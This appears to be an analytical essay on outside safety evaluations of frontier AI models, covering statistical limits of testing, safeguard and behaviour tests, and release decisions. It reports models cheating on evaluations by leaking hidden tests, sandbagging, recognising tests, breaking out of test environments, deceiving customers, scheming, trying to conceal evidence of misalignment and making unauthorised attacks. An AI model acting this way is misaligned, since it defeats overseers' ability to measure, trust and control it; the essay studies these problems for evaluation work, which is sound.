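A model that fails a dangerous task in all 60 of an evaluator's trials might still succeed occasionally if it tried more times.

If the chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

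p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a quick approximation and gives 5%.

For a claim of safety, this means that 60 failures in a row rule out frequent success but not a success rate of one in 25. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Few outside tests of long tasks include nearly that many attempts, because each attempt can take hours and use a lot of computing.

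The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble what a real user would do. An evaluator learns less from ten tries at each of six tasks than from one try at each of 60 different tasks. The limit of 4.9% applies only to the prompts and tools the evaluator used, so a better method could raise the success rate well above it.

### A 2% success rate over 100 attempts

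A low success rate is less reassuring than it looks when people can keep trying. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, it fails on 98%, and the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

So the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. It passes 50% after only 35 attempts.

Evaluators should report how likely someone is to succeed given a realistic number of attempts. Reporting only "a 98% failure rate" would be accurate but misleading if someone could run the model 100 times in an afternoon.

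A success rate of 4.9% is just consistent with no successes in 60 attempts. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance was no more than 5%, the evaluator would need to see about 5,840 attempts without a success.

Success over many attempts matters more when the user can recognise a success. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so 99 failures make little difference. Someone with 100 different sets of instructions for growing a virus, of which two are right, can't tell which two without doing the laboratory work. Evaluators of cyber abilities therefore have the strongest reason to report success over many attempts. However, the attempts may not be independent if the model fails each time for the same reason, and outside a test, a developer may notice 100 dangerous requests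 and ban the account.

### Writing the conclusion

METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate" R&D on frontier projects that take several weeks. The model might still be able to automate part of such a project, a shorter project, or a whole one unreliably. METR added that a more confident judgement would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. The 38 tasks with no upper limit couldn't have supported a stronger conclusion.

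As its tasks have become too easy, METR has relied more on what developers tell it. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its team that tracks AI R&D. METR supplemented this evidence with a small number of its own tests. This approach is probably better for a question as broad as the speed of research at a company, but it makes the conclusion depend more on Anthropic's honesty and its choice of what to measure.

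A conclusion should also name the version of the model and the date. METR (2026) made its observations on September 23, using an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, and published them on November 9. It found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on "verifiable tasks", but this doesn't show how much better the new model is at research that nobody can score automatically. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

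Scores for one model can easily differ, as SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.5 show. The pre-release version scored 53.2% on the specialist-knowledge test in April. Two months later, SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies a score of about 59%. A different checkpoint, harness or treatment of refusals could explain the gap. A reader who knew only that "GPT-5.5" was tested could not choose between the two figures.

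Developers sometimes summarise outside results more loosely than evaluators do. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from substituting for its researchers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing was consistent with these conclusions. But METR had said that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's wording is accurate, but readers could mistake it for a claim that external testing confirmed its conclusions.

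### How tests of safeguards and behaviour differ

| | Capability | Safeguards | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model do something harmful? | Do the protections stop people from using that ability? | Does the model do harmful things that nobody asked for? |
| Version to test | The one with the fewest refusals | The one the public will get, with its filters on | The one the public will get, sometimes with filters off so that the evaluator can see what it attempts |
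| What the evaluator counts | Tasks completed | Harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused, and the effort needed to get past the protections | How often the behaviour occurs when the model has the opportunity |
| Useful comparison | Human experts and earlier models | Earlier safeguards | Earlier models in the same situations |
| Common reason for a falsely reassuring result | Poor elicitation | Testers with less time or skill than real attackers | Too few attempts to catch rare behaviour |

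UK AISI's cyber tests of GPT-5.5 are a good example of capability testing. They included 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, along with simulations of complete attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from beginning to end. The narrow tasks show which steps of an attack a model has mastered, but the simulations are also needed because a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. If it gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it completes all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice its mistakes and recover.

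### Testing safeguards

Safeguards can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. An evaluator has to measure both kinds of failure, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 biology prompts written or selected by experts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best systems on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

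Developers can usually improve one of these figures at the expense of the other. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards and said the margin was temporary while it worked to block fewer harmless requests.

SecureBio also ran BioTIER on GPT-5.5 before release, with OpenAI's biological content filters off. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had with its filters on, but SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion from this about how GPT-5.5 would do in public use.

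A fixed list of prompts tests how safeguards respond to people who ask directly, but not how they hold up against someone determined to get around them, which SecureBio said it had not systematically assessed for GPT-5.5. To test that, evaluators have skilled people attack the system and record how long they need, whether one method works for many different requests, how complete the resulting answers are, and whether the developer's monitoring detects the attack. Evaluators can then report the effort involved, for example that a team of a certain skill found no general way past the safeguards in 80 hours, but they can't conclude that no way exists, just as 60 failures don't prove a success rate of zero.

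### Testing behaviour

In a test of behaviour, the evaluator gives the model an ordinary task and a chance to do something it shouldn't, without asking it to. UK AISI's cybersecurity exercise with GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, was one such test. If the instructions had hinted at supply-chain attacks, the test would have measured obedience rather than what the model does unprompted.

A fairly small test can give a usable estimate of a rate as high as the 29.2% that UK AISI found. With 100 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9 percentage points either side. Rare behaviour is much harder to measure, but it can still matter because people use these models so much. Something a model does once in 10,000 sessions would happen about 100 times a day in a product with a million daily sessions.

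Developers can run far more scenarios than most outsiders. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic's own automated audit of Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Even if all of them had tested for the same behaviour, the audit would have had only about an 18% chance of catching it if it happens once in 10,000 sessions. Evaluators can improve their chances by designing situations that make the behaviour more tempting. But the rate they find is then a weaker guide to how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and the situation may look so artificial that the model recognises it as a test.

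Comparisons between models avoid some of this difficulty. The increase in unauthorised attacks from earlier OpenAI models to GPT-6 Astra is informative even though nobody knows how often a model would have the opportunity for such an attack in real work.

Outside evaluators have done less alignment testing than the risks may soon require. METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 did not try to establish whether the model had any particular alignment properties. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concentrated on capability because it thought that current models' limited abilities were the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. Putting capability first is sensible, since a model that can't carry out a harmful plan is not much of a threat, whatever its goals. But this argument gets weaker with each model whose abilities METR can't put an upper limit on, and METR itself expects alignment to become more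 important as capabilities improve.

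## When the model's behaviour makes results unreliable

A careful evaluator can still get a misleading result because of how the model behaves during the test. A model can raise its score by cheating or lower it by failing on purpose (sandbagging), and it may behave better than usual because it has noticed the test. Very capable models cause a different problem. They pass nearly every task, so the evaluator can't tell how much more they could do.

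### Cheating

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy the task rules out, instead of solving the problem as intended. The score alone doesn't distinguish cheating from a legitimate pass, so evaluators have to look for it in the transcripts, often with automated monitors that flag suspicious runs.

Monitors miss some cases of cheating. In the month after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic corrected several of its published scores because an improved detector had found cases that the original missed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the new detector flagged 11 answers from a set-up that used several agents at once. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, eight answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

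A model may therefore cheat on a problem it could have solved honestly, which makes it hard to decide how to score the cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 runs and passes 60, and the evaluator finds that it cheated in 15 of those 60. The score could be:

- 60%, if the cheats count as passes. This assumes the model could have solved all 15 honestly.
- 45%, if they count as failures. This assumes it could have solved none of them.
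- 53% (45 of 85), if the evaluator drops them. This assumes it would have done as well on them as on the other 85, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on the hardest tasks.

The best solution is to close the loophole and run the tasks again, as Anthropic did with the 11 BrowseComp problems. But an evaluator with a week of access may discover the cheating too late to do this.

Evaluators also have to secure the test environment, because AI agents can break out of it, as some did during an evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

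### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

Cheating had its largest known effect on an outside test in June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR got the final checkpoint, a railfree version of the model, a setup guide and questionnaire answers, and could read the model's raw chain of thought.

METR ran the model on its usual software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same harness, but did not publish a percentage. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests METR used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

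The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, whereas the scores in the 100-run example differed by only 15 percentage points. One reason is that a time horizon can change much faster than a score. If all 100 runs had been on tasks that take a person 16 hours, and b in METR's formula were 1, the horizon would be 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of passes to failures. Counting the cheats as failures would then give 13 hours, dropping them would give 18, and counting them as passes would give 24.

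The other reason is that the model cheated in every usable run of several of METR's most informative long tasks. Whether it counted as failing or passing all of those runs therefore depended on METR's scoring rule. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for those tasks, and so little evidence overall that the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The estimate of more than 270 hours was also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Counting cheats as failures is a reasonable way to measure how much useful work a model can do, but it gives the lowest estimate of ability, so it is not the cautious choice for safety. Finding a way into a hidden test suite takes skill, which the standard method gives no credit for.

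METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it believed that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests more on the developer's figures than on METR's own test.

METR thinks the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as the model itself, can affect the rate of cheating. When the testing company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, the model lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors. Its instructions had told it to do what it takes to maximise profits, and Anthropic was not certain how much that wording contributed.

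*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would make scores easier to interpret, but METR had warned in June that a steep fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

### Evaluation awareness

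Evaluation awareness distorts tests of behaviour the most. Suppose a model would sabotage its user's work in 10% of the situations it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, an evaluator will measure a sabotage rate of 5% and almost certainly see at least one case in 100 runs. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, and 100 runs have a 61% chance of showing no sabotage.

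The easiest sign to find is a statement in the model's reasoning or answer that it is being tested. In preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw so many of these statements that it decided not to give a formal assessment, though it found no egregious misalignment. It had received an early checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, less than two weeks before the release.

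Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. In its summary in Anthropic's system card, Apollo says the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. It was right to say this, because a statement that Apollo had tested the model and found nothing egregious, though true, would have reassured many readers.

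UK AISI tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days and did report results. It looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. It also measured evaluation awareness by counting how often the model brought up being evaluated and by asking it to tell simulated conversations from real ones.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
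| Identified which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would identify the right conversation in a pair 50% of the time. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at recognising tests but mentioned them least. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. The figures for single conversations are harder to interpret without knowing how often each model mistook a real conversation for a test.

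Apollo and UK AISI also got very different impressions of how often Opus 4.6 talks about being tested. They used different scenarios and may have used different snapshots of the model, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. But the difference suggests that how often a model talks about being tested depends as much on the test as on the model.

OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The newer model may be worse at spotting tests, or it may just mention them less. UK AISI's results for Opus 4.6 are a reason not to assume that it is worse at spotting them.

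### Sandbagging

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and sandbagging makes it look less capable. Sandbagging is usually more dangerous for a release decision, because the developer may leave out safeguards that it thinks the model is too weak to need.

Deliberate failure is also harder to find than cheating. An evaluator can often point to the exploit that a cheating model used, but a deliberate failure may look just like a genuine one, or like the result of a poor prompt or a broken tool.

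The clearest evidence that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is a chain of thought in which it plans to fail. Evaluators can also look for suspicious patterns in the scores. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, guessing would give about 25 correct answers. A model that got only 10 right would almost certainly know many of the answers and be avoiding them, because the chance of scoring that low by guessing is well under one in a thousand. But a model that was good at sandbagging would aim for a believable score, such as 40.

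Another warning sign is that a model does much worse on dangerous subjects than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. Refusals can cause the same gap, so the evaluator needs a helpful-only version of the model to rule them out. Fine-tuning is a stronger check. If a small amount of further training on correct answers produces a sudden large improvement, the model probably had the ability already. Few outside evaluators can fine-tune the models they test.

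### Tasks that are too easy

A test is saturated when the strongest models pass nearly all of it. Its scores are still accurate, but they no longer separate strong models from each other, and small changes in the scores produce large changes in the time horizon estimated from them.

With the same 16-hour tasks and the same formula as before, a model that passes 90 of 100 runs has a horizon of 144 hours. If it passes 95, the horizon is 304 hours, and if it passes 98, it is 784. Passing eight more runs therefore raises the horizon from under four working weeks to almost 20, even though the evaluator hasn't tested the model on any task longer than two working days.

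METR's tasks were already close to this point early in 2026. METR acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to near-saturation. Cotra adds that the set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses than measurements.

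Saturation also affects developers' own rules. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out a dangerous level of ability in AI R&D. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work and a survey of its employees. Those may be better evidence than a saturated benchmark, but outsiders can't reproduce them.

METR's main response came on November 20, 2026, in the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Progress on the longer tasks was as fast as ever. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6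 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

The models did much worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

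These tasks are much harder to saturate, but they are slow to score, and experts may disagree about the scores. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. A week-long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week.

Longer tasks also need human times for comparison, which are expensive to collect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. Including the people who failed raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The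 horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR's data are thus much better for showing how fast models are improving than for showing how capable any one model is. Forecasters mostly need the rate of improvement, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how capable it is, because the developer's thresholds are levels of ability. ErnestScribbler also suggests that stronger people may have done the harder tasks. This possible error could affect the trend itself, and only METR has the data to check for it.

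### How far the remedies go

Reading the chain of thought is the easiest remedy and has caught the most problems. It can reveal cheating, sandbagging and awareness of the test if the model reasons openly. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that can detect and report cheating would probably detect worse behaviour too. It credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because such training would have pressured the model to hide its intentions.

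The argument works for a model that doesn't try to hide its behaviour. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than METR's tone suggests, because OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Monitoring caught those attempts, but there is no way to know how many, if any, it missed.

More realistic tasks make a test harder to recognise. Evaluators can measure progress with UK AISI's paired conversations, since a model would correctly identify a perfectly realistic test only 50% of the time. They could build tests from records of real use, with users' permission. But models are getting better at noticing small signs of a simulation, and realistic scenarios take time to build. Apollo had access to Opus 4.6 too briefly to build better ones. Realism can also conflict with safety, because the most convincing way to make an agent think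 it can reach real systems is to give it access to them.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could reveal awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's output. Anthropic used it to look for internal patterns linked to concepts such as deception and evaluation awareness, and also ran behavioural tests while suppressing the patterns linked to awareness. In principle, this shows how the model acts when it isn't aware of being tested, although suppressing one pattern may leave others in place or change the model in other ways.

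A model's internal patterns are also easy to misread. In one of Anthropic's tests, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Some of the active patterns were related to deception, which made it look as if the model was lying. A closer analysis found that the model had already worked out the right answer, which then competed with the tool's answer. An outside evaluator would need white-box access and considerable time to do the same analysis.

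Comparing checkpoints helps mainly with sandbagging. If a model's score on dangerous tasks falls during training while its other scores rise, someone should find out why. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including helpful-only ones, and based its assessment of dangerous abilities on the highest score any of them achieved. A model would have to underperform at every stage to defeat this method. But the snapshots also differed in their strengths for reasons unrelated to sandbagging, so a drop in one score is weak evidence of it. Outside evaluators often get only one or two checkpoints and no access to the training records that could explain a change.

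Since each remedy has gaps, developers combine them. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that simulations, interpretability, monitoring of early use and external testing had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6. Anthropic also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment. The case depends mostly on the second claim, because finding no evidence means little if the model could have hidden it.

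Apollo's testing was inconclusive, and UK AISI warned that a model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

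## Using the results in the release decision

Evaluators usually report a result to the developer's technical staff first, often before testing has finished. The staff may recognise a fault in the test, or know that a newer checkpoint behaves differently. The developer can then fix the problem, dispute the finding, argue that it applies only to the version tested, or accept the risk.

After a developer fixes a fault, someone has to test the model again, ideally the evaluator that found the fault, because a developer checking its own fix may try only the attack it has already seen. UK AISI retested OpenAI's biological safeguards in this way in 2025. METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 came three working days before the release, which would have left little time for a retest.

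The developer's staff combine the outside results with their own and compare the evidence with the company's threshold policy. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These policies describe levels of dangerous ability and the protections a model needs at each level. A developer can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold if it adds the required protections. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections of ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels, without having determined whether the model needed them.

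The public learns about the evaluator's findings mostly from the system card. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary of its work, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. System cards usually come out on release day, so readers who spot a problem are too late to affect the release decision.

### Who decides

The developer decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, an advisory group of staff makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and the board can reverse the leaders' decision. Neither the United States nor Britain requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model, though some bills in Congress would let the government block a release.

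An evaluator that disagrees with the developer can ask for more tests, refuse to sign off on a summary it finds misleading, or decline to give an assessment, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing its objections would put more pressure on the developer, but the access agreement may not allow it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it let METR announce that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it had not been published.

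Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to UK AISI. The institute could not require Anthropic to submit it.

### Claude Opus 4

It is hard for outsiders to show that a third-party test changed a release, because developers rarely publish what they planned before seeing the result or what they changed afterwards.

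The clearest known case of an evaluator advising against a release is Apollo's work on Opus 4. Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model and advised against deploying it because of how often it schemed and deceived in testing. Anthropic disclosed the advice in its system card, and Fortune (2025) and Wiggers (2025) reported it.

Anthropic didn't release that snapshot. It explained that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, and that the company had since largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own tests had also found deceptive behaviour in early versions.

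But Apollo did not test the final version. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such a warning and then did not bring Apollo back. The commenter thought other companies were far worse because they neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions.

*Notes on Claude 4 system card* gives a more specific reason for a retest. Anthropic had hired Apollo partly to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, and an obvious fault can hide subtler ones, because testers may blame it for behaviour that has another cause. If some of the deception had nothing to do with the system prompt, fixing the model's response to system prompts would have left that deception in place. The post still says that the release was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that letting anyone test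 the model had some value.

The public record therefore shows that Apollo gave a warning, and that Anthropic changed the model and was open about both. It doesn't show that the warning caused the change, because Anthropic already knew about some of the behaviour. A second test by Apollo would have given much better evidence that the fix had worked.

### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. On April 7, Anthropic published the model's system card but gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work.

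METR focused on whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research. One test used an unpublished machine-learning task with five key insights to find. According to *METR*, an online summary of the evaluation, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, build and test the same ideas. But the model judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

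These results probably don't explain the restricted release. Anthropic was worried mainly about what outsiders could do with the model's hacking skills, which METR's research task didn't measure. Keeping the model from the public also does little to reduce the risk METR was studying, since Anthropic's own researchers could still use it to speed up their work. METR's evidence was more relevant to how Anthropic should use the model internally.

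*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei has since named the delay to Mythos as one of several safety measures that hurt the company commercially. The commercial harm is some evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, but not that an outside evaluator persuaded it to.

### Delayed releases later in 2026

On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including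 by accessing government websites without authorisation.

UK AISI saw unauthorised attacks in its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Those results may have made OpenAI more cautious about the next version, but the company's public explanation doesn't cite them as a reason.

Anthropic announced delays of its own on November 30, and reporters described them differently. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas is probably right about the six weeks, because he quotes a passage in Amodei's essay that refers to pretraining.

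Johnson quotes the essay's description of two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

Outside evaluators could have contributed to any of these decisions. METR, SecureBio and Accenture were already working inside the company, and outside testers have found weak classifiers before. However, Amodei said the pretraining delay was not a response to any specific incident, and he wrote that "we found" the classifiers fell short. None of the delays in 2026 can yet be traced to a specific outside result. If developers want people to believe that outside testing affects their decisions, they should say which findings led to which changes.

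### Reviewing the developer's argument

Testing a model isn't the only way an outsider can inform a decision. An evaluator can also review the developer's risk report.

METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Opus 4 and 4.1. For each major claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. Keeping these questions separate lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

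METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without putting it into words that a monitor could read. METR thought this unlikely to create a serious risk.

METR's review led to changes in the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic dealt with more of the original problems than the difference between these counts. But Anthropic had already released both models, so the review could improve only the report's argument and future decisions.

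### The February 2026 risk report

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its automated tests were close to saturated.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

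- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every employee had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring.
- Its title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next safety level. One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up only with them, which could have pushed the results in one direction, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
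- Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five never directly answered the question.

METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge the model's effect on their work, because its own experiments had shown that such judgements can be unreliable.

The argument had another gap, which better survey questions would not have fixed. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but progress could become dangerously fast before that point. Research could move much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose its direction.

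METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating an important field.

Some of that evidence can't have informed the release decision. Anthropic had to decide before the public had used the model, and METR finished its review on April 27, more than two months after the release. The conclusion may have been right all along, but Anthropic had not made an adequate case for it.

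The review did lead to corrections. METR wrote one version of its review about the report as it stood and another that reflected the changes it expected Anthropic to make, including a clearer account of the missing answer. METR (2026) had done the same in March for Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Publishing both versions is good practice because readers can see which problems the developer fixed only after an outsider pointed them out.

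### The August 2026 risk report

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, says the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less sure of it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

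METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned some of the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

METR saw extensive internal data for the section on automated research because it was also assessing how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. The November review found only that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, of METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

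This is compatible with METR's view that the catastrophic risk was still low. An early-warning threshold is useful only if a model reaches it before the risk becomes serious, so that the developer has time to prepare. However, METR's warning came almost four months after the date it referred to, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime, so reviews need to be much faster to provide early warning.

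### No danger found, below the threshold, and justified

Announcements about testing often fail to distinguish three claims that each need different evidence: that testers found no danger, that any danger is below a threshold, and that the release is justified.

| Claim | What it takes to support it | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers found no danger | Results from tests that could have detected the danger | The evaluator |
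| The danger is below a threshold | A clear threshold, and evidence about everything it covers | The developer, or an evaluator with enough internal access |
| The release is justified | A comparison of the benefits and remaining risks with the alternatives, such as waiting or limiting access | At present, the developer |

Finding no danger is little evidence that a model is safe if the test was weak, as Apollo warned about its own tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's survey had a similar weakness, because its answers were too coarse to establish that the risk was very low.

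A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, because otherwise the commitment means little. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes. Such a revision may be an improvement, but the developer should also report how its models do under the old threshold, so that readers can tell whether the risk has changed or only the threshold has.

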